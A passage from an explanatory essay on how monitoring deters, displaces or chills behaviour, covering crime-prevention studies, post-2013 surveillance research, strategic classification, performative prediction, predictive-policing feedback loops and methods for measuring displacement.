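Deterrence spreads when people overestimate how much is monitored. A fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England had live cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three. Vandalism and graffiti fell sharply across the whole fleet. Local schoolchildren had heard about vandals getting caught, and one of the camera buses had toured their schools, but they didn't know how few buses had cameras.

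People can also overestimate what a system detects. When a university library installed an electronic security system, thefts of audiovisual cassettes fell as much as thefts of books, although the system couldn't detect cassettes. When security staff at an electronics warehouse in New Jersey began counting the camcorders and video recorders every day, thefts of those items fell, and so did thefts of portable CD players, which nobody was counting.

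Offenders are discouraged when a crime takes more effort or brings less reward. On one British housing estate, burglars often broke in to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention scheme replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell across the estate. Suppose a meter holds £50 and a burglar needs to expect at least £20 to justify the effort and risk of a break-in. If 60 per cent of homes have meters, the average haul is £30 and burglary is worthwhile. If 30 per cent have them, the average is £15, and the burglar has no reason to break into any home on the estate. This assumes that burglars can't tell from outside which homes still have meters. The scheme also included other measures, so replacing the meters may not explain the whole reduction.

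### Why the benefit can fade

Clarke and Weisburd describe both mechanisms as exaggerated beliefs, but the burglar in this example isn't mistaken, because burglary still wouldn't pay if the burglar knew exactly how many meters remain. On the buses, a child who learned that only two of the 80 had working cameras would have much less to fear. Clarke and Weisburd accept that offenders may call such a bluff, as some drink-drivers did during crackdowns, but add that the crimes prevented in the meantime may still make it worthwhile. If the offence is a craze, the bluff may even last until the craze is over.

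People who stop when coverage is low haven't always overestimated the risk. Annoying phone calls fell by about 20 per cent in parts of New Jersey after the introduction of Caller ID, which shows the caller's number, although only 1 to 2 per cent of customers had the device. The risk builds up with repetition, as it does for garages that break up many stolen cars. At 2 per cent coverage, someone who rings 50 different numbers has a 64 per cent chance of reaching at least one device, so persistent callers who knew the true coverage could still have good reason to stop.

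Diffusion is also easy to claim too quickly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that thefts and vandalism in the University of Surrey's car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera went up. They fell just as much in the one car park the camera didn't cover. Offenders may well have been unsure of the camera's range. But guards also made six arrests in the first few months, and if those six people had each been responsible for about 12 incidents a year, stopping them would account for the whole fall, including in the uncovered car park. The camera might also have had no effect, if crime at the university was falling anyway.

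Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that when they wrote, nobody had set out to measure diffusion. Their examples were chance findings, so they are better evidence of how diffusion could work than of how often it happens.

### Reading and searching after the 2013 disclosures

People who are unsure what is monitored can also stop doing things that are legal, which legal scholars call a chilling effect. Much of the evidence comes from June 2013, when leaked documents revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had been going on for years, so researchers could study what happened when people found out about it.

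In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker tracked 282 Google search terms in 11 countries through 2013. The terms came from a Department of Homeland Security watchlist, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get somebody into trouble. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

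Google's data give each term's relative popularity on a scale from 0 to 100, so they can't show how many searches disappeared. Some people may also have switched search engines. Marthews and Tucker point out that DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused rival, still had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but even a rival that small could easily have absorbed the missing searches. If one Google search in 1,000 used a sensitive term, a 10 per cent fall in those searches would be only 0.01 per cent of all Google searches.

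In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney used actual page views from Wikipedia. He tracked 48 articles matching the Department's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the disclosures. He then estimated the sudden change in June 2013 separately from the trends before and after it.

| Articles | Sudden change in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
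|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | −34% | Still rising |
| The same, without "Hamas" | −24% | Changed from rising to falling |
| 30 of the most privacy-sensitive | −26% | Changed from rising to falling |
| Domestic security agencies | −19%, not significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure | −2%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Still rising |

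Penney reasonably left out the "Hamas" article because two wars in Gaza had sent its traffic soaring, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on that choice. The evidence for a sudden fall doesn't depend on it, though 15 points of the 24 per cent fall may reflect the drop across Wikipedia as a whole. Subtracting them leaves a fall of about 9 per cent, close to Marthews and Tucker's estimate for searches.

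The comparison with security agencies is weaker than it looks, because a significant fall of 26 per cent and a non-significant one of 19 per cent may not really differ. When Penney corrected for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the next month's, the falls were 25 and 7 per cent, which is better evidence of a difference. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the later fall could be that interest fading.

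Preibusch found that changes in people's privacy behaviour after the disclosures faded quickly. Penney presents his results as evidence of a longer-lasting change, but the two studies measured different things. Preibusch looked at Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Somebody could lose interest in Tor and still avoid reading about dirty bombs. In a Pew Research Center survey, 11 per cent said they had avoided search terms that they thought might attract scrutiny.

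Together, these studies make a modest chilling effect likely in the months after June 2013. They are much weaker evidence about how long it lasted or how much of the reading moved elsewhere.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether police facial recognition reduces political unrest in China. Local police buy more of the technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead tested whether weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect in places that already had more police facial recognition.

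A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase cut it by more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by other parts of local government made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the explanation that well-run or technologically advanced places simply have less unrest.

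The authorities didn't assign facial recognition at random, and the places that bought it might also have censored more news of protests. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. That makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. People might also have moved their protests to places with less facial recognition, or complained in private instead.

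Even if unrest really fell, the study can't distinguish deterrence from removal. Police may identify new faces at a protest, follow people they suspect or frighten others into staying home. The authorities might count every protest that didn't happen as a success, whether it would have been a riot or a peaceful complaint about unpaid wages.

### Activists who withdrew or became less visible

For *Pushed Into the Shadows* (2026), the UN special rapporteur Gina Romero and the academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray gathered testimonies from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 countries who had been targets of digital surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, some censored themselves, stayed away from protests, avoided certain people or stopped using social media. Others carried on less visibly, using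 encrypted messages, VPNs or milder language. These effects could occur even when people only thought someone was watching them.

The study is good evidence of the range of responses, but it can't show how common they are, because its sample was limited to people whom surveillance had already affected. It may also have missed people who quit activism altogether and lost contact with the groups that researchers approach.

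### When lost lawful activity counts as success

Monitoring can deter lawful behaviour more easily than the behaviour it is meant to detect. A curious reader loses little by skipping an article about explosives, so even a slight fear of attracting attention may be enough to put them off. Somebody planning an attack values the information much more and has a stronger reason to make the effort to hide.

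Suppose a system flags every visit it detects to a set of such articles. Before people hear about the system, it flags 1,000 visits a month, 10 of them by people planning harm. Afterwards, lawful visits fall by 300 a month, and the planners make half of their visits through an anonymous browser, where the system can't detect them.

| | Flagged before | Flagged after | Actual visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
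| Lawful visits | 990 | 690 | 690 |
| Visits by people planning harm | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 695 | 700 |

The planners read as much as before, and all 300 of the visits that really stopped were lawful. The system used to detect all of the dangerous visits and now detects only half. The agency could still report that suspicious activity had fallen by 30 per cent.

A survey could confirm that people were reading less about explosives, but not that this was a benefit. An evaluator would need to estimate lawful and harmful visits separately, and count the lost lawful reading as a drawback.

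## What happens when the system is retrained on changed behaviour

Developers usually deal with changed behaviour by retraining the system on recent data and deploying the new version, and people then adapt to that version too. Computer scientists have worked out when this cycle settles down and how good the final system is. But most of their results assume that developers eventually find out what really happened in each case, and developers of monitoring systems often don't.

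### Changing the input to change the decision

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the problem as a game. An institution publishes a rule that classifies people by their features, *x*. Each person can then change *x* to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*, and does so if:

*gain from a better decision > c(x, x′)*

In the paper's opening example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books at home to decide whom to admit. Parents who know this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

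Suppose an AI-text detector scores essays from 0 to 100. AI-written essays score 70 or more and honest ones score less, so a school flags every essay that scores at least 70. Lowering a score by one point takes a minute of rewording, and students will reword an essay to avoid a flag if it takes less than 20 minutes. They can lower a score from 88 to 69 in 19 minutes, so AI-written essays that originally scored between 70 and 88 now avoid being flagged.

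The school can anticipate this by flagging every essay that scores 51 or more. An AI-written essay that scores 70 would now need 20 minutes of rewording to reach 50, so the student doesn't bother. An honest essay that scores 69 needs only 19 minutes, so the student rewords it. Once everyone has responded, the school flags every AI-written essay and no honest ones. But honest students who scored between 51 and 69 have had to reword their own work. Hardt and colleagues don't count this against the rule, because they judge a rule only by whether it classifies people correctly.

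The solution also depends on knowing the costs. If honest students need two minutes per point, those who scored from 60 to 69 won't reword their essays, and the school will wrongly flag them. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimates were somewhat wrong, but they simulated the spammers' responses. (A field experiment in Kenya, discussed later, measured such costs.)

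Finding a good rule is also much harder when costs are complicated. Hardt and colleagues give fast methods for simple kinds of cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, for costs in general, no fast method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve. This result assumes that P and PLS, two classes of computational problem, are different, as computer scientists believe.

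### Gaming and real improvement

A student who rewords an AI-written essay to get past a detector is gaming it, because AI still wrote the essay, while a student who responds to the detector by writing the essay themselves has improved. Hardt and colleagues assume that all changes are gaming, but *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) allows a change in someone's features to also change the true answer, which here is whether AI wrote the essay.

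One example is a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The lender's software penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half of the debt, and the score goes up. The applicant may now be more likely to repay the loan, because there is less interest to pay, or less likely, because the applicant has nothing left for an emergency. The lender may not find out for years which effect was larger.

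The same road camera picture can show either improvement or gaming, because a driver with no phone in sight may have put it away or may be holding it low.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extend this to any model whose deployment changes the data, whether or not people are trying to game it. They write *θ* for the model's settings and *D(θ)* for the data that result from deploying it. The performative risk is the model's average loss, or error, on those data:

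*PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)*

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A stable model has the lowest loss of all the available models on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. Developers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check whether it is optimal, they would have to know what data every other model would produce.

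Suppose a road authority can choose between a lenient camera and a strict one. The lenient camera misses half of the drivers using phones but never flags an innocent driver. The strict camera misses a quarter of the drivers using phones and flags 3 per cent of innocent drivers. Of every 10,000 drivers, 1,000 use a phone under the lenient camera, but only 200 do under the strict one.

| Camera in use | Drivers using a phone | Errors by the lenient camera on these drivers | Errors by the strict camera on these drivers |
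|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 500 | 520 |
| Strict | 200 | 100 | 344 |

The strict camera is optimal, because it makes 344 errors when in use and the lenient one makes 500. But it isn't stable. When the strict camera is in use, so few drivers use phones that most of its errors are false alarms, and developers who retrain on its data will see that the lenient camera would have made only 100 errors. If they switch, phone use goes back up fivefold, to 1,000, and the lenient camera makes 500 errors. On the new data, the strict camera would have made 520, so the developers keep the lenient one.

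Retraining might also never settle on one camera. Suppose the strict camera flagged only 2 per cent of innocent drivers. On data collected under the lenient camera, the strict camera would make 430 errors and the lenient one 500, so the developers would switch to the strict camera. On data collected under the strict camera, the strict camera would make 246 errors and the lenient one 100, so they would switch back, and the cycle would repeat for ever.

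### When repeated retraining settles down

In repeated retraining, each new model is the one that does best on the data produced by the last:

*θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(now))*

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a single stable model if:

*ε < γ / β*

Here *ε* limits how much the data change when the model changes. The number *γ* is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. People's response has to be weak compared with how strongly the data determine the best model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ/γ*, which is less than 1.

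Suppose a district would have 100 burglaries a month without patrols. Police patrol in proportion to the forecast, and every burglary they forecast prevents half a burglary. A forecast of 100 leads to 50 burglaries, so the next forecast is 50. That leads to 75 burglaries, and a forecast of 75 leads to 62.5. The forecasts close in on about 67, where forecast and outcome agree. If each forecast burglary prevented a whole one, the forecasts would go 100, 0, 100, 0 and never settle. (With squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is just that each forecast burglary prevents less than one.)

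Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly. This result doesn't apply to the two-camera example, because the developers choose between two fixed cameras and can't make small adjustments.

The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever and however often developers deploy it. That doesn't fit the Chilean fish vendors, who learned over a month of inspections to hide their hake. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer versions of the theory in which the data also depend on what people were doing before. These versions can describe slow learning. But if developers have to wait for real people to adapt to each model, finding a good one may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

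They also know of no real-world dataset that records how people respond to a range of deployed models. Researchers instead use synthetic data or take a real dataset and simulate the response, as Perdomo and colleagues did with credit records. There is little evidence of how often real monitoring systems meet the theorems' conditions.

### When nobody records the true answer

Calculating performative risk requires a label for each case, meaning the answer the model should have given. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that if developers could work out the labels automatically, they wouldn't need the model. Developers may have to pay people to label the new data, or wait years to see who defaults on a loan.

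People who hide their behaviour or move elsewhere make this worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 phone incidents a month, 350 moved to other roads. On the monitored road, the camera recorded 120 of the 150 open incidents but only 20 of the 200 hidden ones. Suppose reviewers label every picture but can't see the phone in the other 180 hidden incidents.

| Incidents counted | Actual | Recorded | Share recorded |
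|---|---|---|---|
| Those the reviewers can see | 170 | 140 | 82% |
| All on the monitored road | 350 | 140 | 40% |
| All, including other roads | 700 | 140 | 20% |

The reviewers would conclude that the camera is doing slightly better than the 80 per cent it scored in testing. If the developers retrained it on these labels, they would be teaching it that 180 pictures of drivers with hidden phones show innocent drivers. It might then miss the 20 hidden phones it used to find.

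Better labels would correct the figure for the monitored road but not the figure for all roads. If all 1,000 incidents had moved to other roads, the camera could classify every remaining picture correctly. Its performative risk would then be zero, but the harm would be unchanged.

Even a forecast that matches the outcomes can be a poor one. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecast can be stable and agree with the outcomes in every group of cases anyone checks, yet have the worst performative risk available. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an event happens with whatever probability somebody forecasts. If the forecast is always 50 per cent, the event happens half of the time, so the forecast looks accurate, but it doesn't help anyone tell in which cases the event will happen. A forecast of 0 or 100 per cent would have been right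 every time.

### Police records from places the police already patrol

A monitoring system also affects which incidents are recorded. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) describes how New York City used data from several departments to predict which buildings had been illegally divided into smaller homes. Previously, 13 per cent of the complaints that inspectors followed up had led to an order to vacate the building. With the predictions, more than 70 per cent of inspections did. This made much better use of inspectors' time, but the results give no information about the buildings that nobody inspected.

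If developers retrain on such records, the system may keep sending inspectors or police to the same places. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. Using a national health survey and census data, they estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. But police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

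Lum and Isaac then ran the published version of PredPol's algorithm on the police records. The algorithm mostly picked places that the records already over-represented, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In a further simulation, they assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked.

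Some critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is right, but the feedback depends on the assumed 20 per cent. Extra patrols probably do turn up more drug offences, because police mostly discover these by looking. But victims report burglaries, so if patrols deter burglars, they could reduce the number recorded. Jabri did find fewer serious crimes in the boxes that PredPol sent to police.

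There is less evidence from real deployments. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties, and found that they fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. Eleven departments supplied arrest data. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day, so there was no sign of the extra arrests that would drive the feedback. This isn't strong evidence against the feedback, because almost no department would show whether its officers had followed the predictions.

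### Why a small difference can grow

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback with a model of one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

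Suppose a police visit to area A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to area B 11 per cent. Police who divided their visits in proportion to these rates would make 52 per cent of them in B, but in the urn model B ends up with all of them. B's records grow slightly faster, which brings more visits to B and so still more records. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split is random and depends on the records the police started with, so they never learn that the rates are equal.

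The result about B holds only in the long run, which can be extremely long. If the two areas start with equal and fairly large numbers of records, A's records would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B got even 90 per cent of the visits. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, as does forgetting old records, which PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues added forgetting to the model and used Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to one area, although that area had only 57 per cent of the pair's estimated drug use.

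Reports from residents weaken the feedback because they come in regardless of where the police go. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports don't remove the feedback, but what remains can be small. If residents' reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives B 53.6 per cent of the visits in the 10 and 11 per cent example, which is close to the correct 52.4. For the two Oakland areas it gives 60 per cent instead of 57. Both figures depend on residents of each area reporting crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

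One remedy is to discard some of the records from places the police visit often. Suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B and find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping only 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's leaves nine from each, so the areas correctly appear equal.

The correction works if officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas and the crime rates stay the same. Either assumption may fail once offenders respond to the patrols. If they hide better where they see more police, discarding records from those areas will make them look safer than they are.

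### Why using past detections can gain nothing

The economists Che, Kim and Mierendorff study a monitor whose targets change over time and respond to it. Suppose a regulator watches a market that switches unpredictably between high and low risk, spending half the time in each. Offences happen only in high-risk periods, when undetected ones do $1,000 of harm a day. Full monitoring stops all of them and costs $300 a day. If the regulator considers only today, monitoring is worthwhile when the chance of high risk is above 30 per cent.

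A regulator who ignores past detections always puts the chance at 50 per cent. Expected harm is then $500 a day, so the regulator monitors all the time and pays $300 a day.

A short-sighted regulator may save no money by using the detections. Each detection proves that the market is at high risk, and each quiet day of monitoring lowers the estimated probability of high risk. Suppose this estimate falls to 30 per cent. Expected harm is now $300 a day, the same as the cost of monitoring, so the regulator has no reason to lower the estimate further. If monitoring stops, no new evidence arrives, and the estimate drifts back up because the market may have changed. The regulator therefore monitors just enough to keep the estimate at 30 per cent. The estimate never reaches, say, 10 per cent, where stopping would save $200 a day. At 30 per cent, the regulator loses $300 a day with or without monitoring,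 so its long-run average loss is the same as if it had ignored the data.

This result depends on monitoring being the only way to detect an offence. If victims or whistleblowers also report some offences, a week without reports is informative even when nobody is monitoring. The estimate can then fall below 30 per cent, and short-sighted use of the data does save money, provided there are enough reports.

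A more far-sighted regulator keeps monitoring even when its estimate falls below 30 per cent. This loses money that day, but it may reveal a high-risk period, when monitoring saves $700 a day. If the estimate falls far enough, the regulator cuts back to partial monitoring but doesn't stop. Che and colleagues prove that this approach costs less in the long run than either ignoring the data or using them short-sightedly, except when the risk is so low or so high that all three regulators would do the same.

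So far, the number of offences has depended only on the state of the market. When Che and colleagues let people choose, each person offends if the chance of detection is lower than the gain divided by the penalty. For a gain of $100 and a penalty of $400, the threshold is 25 per cent. A regulator who could make a binding promise to monitor 26 per cent of the time would deter everyone, but the model assumes that it can't. People know that if nobody offended, the regulator would stop monitoring to save money. Offences therefore settle at a level that makes monitoring just worth its cost.

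If the regulator ignores the data or uses them short-sightedly, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce offences, because the regulator responds by monitoring less. A far-sighted regulator monitors more than current offences justify, to learn from the results. People expect this extra monitoring, much as they would if the regulator could promise it, so they offend less. Heavier penalties then reduce offending further.

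Far-sighted monitoring never leads to a greater total loss than ignoring the data. Che and colleagues prove that it reduces offences compared with short-sighted use, but they do not prove that it does so compared with ignoring the data. Their formulas also imply that short-sighted use leads to at least as many offences as ignoring the data does. The total loss is the same in those two cases only because the regulator spends less on monitoring under short-sighted use.

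The advantage disappears if people can see the same detections as the regulator. They can then work out the regulator's estimate at every moment and offend just often enough to make monitoring break even, so the regulator gains nothing from further exploration. This is a reason not to publish a live record of detections at each site, but a much weaker reason to withhold the quarterly or yearly totals that governments publish for road cameras, which would give drivers only a rough idea of the current estimate for any one site.

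The model makes several other strong assumptions. The regulator knows how often the risk changes and how often chances to offend arise, and never raises a false alarm. Each offender is one of very many people and ignores any effect they have on future monitoring. People who get a chance to offend know that the risk is high, but the regulator doesn't.

Most importantly for monitoring, nobody in the model can move or hide, so a drop in detected violations is always evidence that the risk has fallen. Among the Chilean fish vendors, a drop could also have meant that they had learned to keep the hake out of sight. In that case, a regulator who followed the model would cut back on inspections because vendors had become better at evading them.

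## How to tell a real reduction from an illusory one

A regulator needs to know what caused a fall in recorded incidents before acting on it. The fall can be misleading in four ways, which the regulator can detect through different observations.

| Why the gain misleads | Example | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents moved outside the measured area | Drivers use their phones on the next road | Incidents rise on nearby roads but not on similar roads far away |
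| The detection rate fell | Drivers hold their phones lower | A measure that doesn't depend on the camera shows no fall, or a smaller one |
| The effect was temporary | Drivers are careful until they learn where the cameras are | Incidents rise again as the monitoring continues |
| The sites were chosen at a peak | The cameras go up after an unusually bad year | Similar sites without cameras improve too |

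Several of these can happen at once. At Rajasthan's fixed checkpoints, for example, police caught fewer drunk drivers, probably because many had switched to other roads.

A temporary effect is the easiest to detect, because the evaluator only has to keep counting and report the results month by month. A fall of 40 per cent for three months followed by three months with no fall averages 20 per cent over the six months, although neither period had a fall of that size.

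### Sites chosen at their worst

Statisticians use the term regression to the mean for the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a city has 1,000 streets, and each has 10 crimes in an average year. Through luck alone, about 49 of them will have 16 or more crimes in any given year, and those 49 will average about 17. If the city puts cameras there, they will probably average about 10 the next year, a fall of roughly 40 per cent, even if the cameras do nothing. (Real streets also differ in their underlying crime rates, so the effect is usually smaller.)

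A comparison group chosen in the same way solves the problem. Weisburd and Green's *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* discusses a trial in Minneapolis that randomly assigned 55 of 110 hot spots to extra patrols. Emergency calls about crime fell significantly at 13 of the hot spots with extra patrols, but also at seven of the 55 without them. Regression to the mean, a citywide trend or chance could explain those seven. The evaluator doesn't need to know which, because all three should affect both groups about equally. Total crime calls fell by 19 per cent in the group with extra patrols and 6 per cent in the other, so the extra patrols seem to have made calls about 14 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

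An evaluator without a comparison group can choose sites using one year's data and take the baseline from the next year, before monitoring starts. In the 1,000-street example, the baseline would be about 10 instead of 17. This would have helped in Croydon, where the Met had no comparison area.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a simple way to compare what happened around a target area with what happened inside it:

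*quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)*

*A* is the number of incidents in the target area, *B* the number in a buffer zone around it and *C* the number in a comparison area. The 0 means before the monitoring and the 1 means after. Dividing by *C* adjusts for trends that affect all three areas.

Suppose incidents fall from 200 to 120 in the target area and rise from 300 to 330 in the buffer, while the comparison area stays at 1,000. Divided by the comparison area's count, the buffer figure rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and the target figure falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The quotient is the buffer's change divided by the target's, 0.03 / −0.08 = −0.375, so displacement offsets 37.5 per cent of the direct reduction.

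| Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The buffer gained more than the target area |
| Between 0 and 1 | The buffer gained, but less than the target area |
| 0 | No change in the buffer relative to the comparison area |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancelled all of the gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement outweighed the gain |

These readings, which match those in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C*, apply only if the target area improved. If incidents had risen in both the target area and the buffer, the quotient would be positive and look like a diffusion of benefits.

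The quotient also does not include a margin of error. If incidents are independent events, the buffer's rise of 30 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 49 either way. That uncertainty alone would allow any quotient from 0.24, a modest diffusion of benefits, to −0.99, almost complete displacement.

An evaluator can get a margin of error for the total effect by adding the changes instead of dividing them. The target area and buffer together went from 500 incidents to 450, a fall of 50 with a margin of about 60. The fall of 80 in the target area has a margin of only 35, so the direct effect is clear even though the total effect could be zero. (Chance variation in the comparison area would widen all of these margins.)

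Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, shows how unstable the quotient can be. The study looked at crime around public housing that Milwaukee was redeveloping. For crimes against people in a ring 1,000 to 2,000 feet from the site, the quotient was −1.42 when Cahill compared 15 months before the main construction period with 15 months after it, but −0.02 with 18 months on each side. These crimes had barely fallen in the target area, so the quotient's denominator was close to zero, which magnifies small changes. Cahill recommends the quotient for its simplicity but calls its results descriptive.

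A precise quotient could still mislead if incidents move somewhere other than the buffer. In the worked example, 30 of the 80 incidents that left the target area moved into the buffer. The quotient depends on what happened to the other 50:

| The other 50 incidents | Quotient | Share of the 80 that moved |
|---|---|---|
| All stop | −0.375 | 37.5% |
| 40 move beyond the buffer and 10 stop | −0.375 | 87.5% |
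| 40 move into the comparison area and 10 stop | −0.20 | 87.5% |

When incidents move beyond the buffer, the quotient stays the same. When they move into the comparison area, they look like part of a general rise in crime, so the displacement seems smaller than it would if those 40 incidents had stopped.

### Why randomising streets isn't enough

Random assignment makes patrolled and unpatrolled streets similar at the start, but it doesn't stop crime from moving between them. Suppose 100 streets have 10 crimes each, and police patrol a random half of them. Two crimes move from each patrolled street to an unpatrolled one. The patrolled streets now have 8 crimes each and the others have 12, so the patrols seem to have cut crime by a third, even though the total is still 1,000. Each displaced crime counts twice in the comparison because it lowers the patrolled streets' total and raises the others'.

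Diffusion of benefits makes the effect look too small, because crime falls on the comparison streets too. Tobón's *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime* reports that car theft in Medellín fell by about 56 per cent where police added patrols and also fell in nearby hot spots. Using those hot spots as the comparison would have understated the benefit.

### Buffer zones and the crime they can hide

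One solution, used in Bogotá, is to choose comparison sites outside the buffers around the monitored sites. Weisburd and Green tried to add buffers to the Minneapolis trial after it was over. They argue that studies designed to find a direct effect are usually bad at finding displacement and tend to report none.

The trial's hot spots only had to be more than a block apart, so when Weisburd and Green drew two-block buffers around 20 of them, nine overlapped. The buffers also had so much crime of their own that displaced crime could be hard to detect. At one hot spot, a change of 49 calls in a year was statistically significant, but the surrounding buffer had 1,116 calls. If all 49 had moved there, the buffer's total would have risen by about 4 per cent, and two yearly counts of that size typically differ by about 47 through chance alone. If some crime moved into the buffer while the patrols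 deterred other crime there, the two effects could also cancel out.

A study can make up for this by pooling many sites. If each site were like that one and had its own separate buffer, an evaluator would need about eight sites for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the displacement if all 49 calls moved, about 30 if half moved, and about 117 if a quarter moved. These are minimums, because real crime counts vary more than independent events would and comparison buffers add variation of their own.

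Weisburd and Green looked for displacement only around hot spots where calls had fallen significantly. This selection favours places where calls fell by chance, and a chance fall doesn't displace crime. They recommend studying displacement separately, in places where the direct effect is already clear and both the target area and the buffer have enough crime to measure. The later study in Jersey City followed much of this advice.

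Maps can also give a misleading impression of spillover. *Measuring Potential Diffusion of Benefits and Crime Displacement Near Public Surveillance Systems* (Lowry and La Vigne, 2011) evaluated cameras in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington. Maps of where crime was concentrated suggested that benefits had spread beyond the cameras' view, but stricter statistical tests found no evidence of this.

Wide buffers leave fewer comparison sites. In Bogotá, 1,163 of the trial's streets got no extra patrols, but only 164 of those were more than 500 metres from a street that did. Those 164 also weren't typical, because streets in busy areas nearly always ended up near a patrolled street. Blattman and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each street based on its chance of ending up in its group. They also simulated the random assignment thousands of times to see how large an effect chance alone could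 produce. The more spillover they allowed for, the larger that effect could be. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) re-analyses the trial with a different method and urges caution about reading the results as evidence of displacement.

Some evaluators want to know the effect at an exact distance, such as 100 metres. Sadeghpour and Hartman (2026), in *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings*, point out that researchers rarely have crime counts for a circle exactly 100 metres from each site, so they have to estimate them from nearby data. In simulations, the resulting bias shrank when the crime data were denser but not when the trial had more sites. A large trial with coarse data could therefore give a precise but wrong answer. The problem is worst close to the monitored sites, where effects are often largest.

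### Randomising whole neighbourhoods

If people mostly move within their own neighbourhood, researchers can assign whole neighbourhoods to either the monitored or the comparison group. Crime that moves to the next street then still counts in the neighbourhood's total. *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends this kind of design to researchers mainly concerned about bias in the estimated overall effect.

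The disadvantage is that statistical power depends mainly on the number of neighbourhoods. Suppose neighbourhoods average 10 crimes per street, with a standard deviation of 1 between neighbourhoods. A trial would need about 63 neighbourhoods with monitoring and 63 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 9.5. Adding streets from the same neighbourhoods would help very little.

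A trial like this measures the total effect within neighbourhoods but can't separate the direct effect from the spillover. To do that, researchers can vary the share of streets that get the monitoring. They first assign each neighbourhood a share at random, then choose that share of its streets at random. An invented example shows what they could learn:

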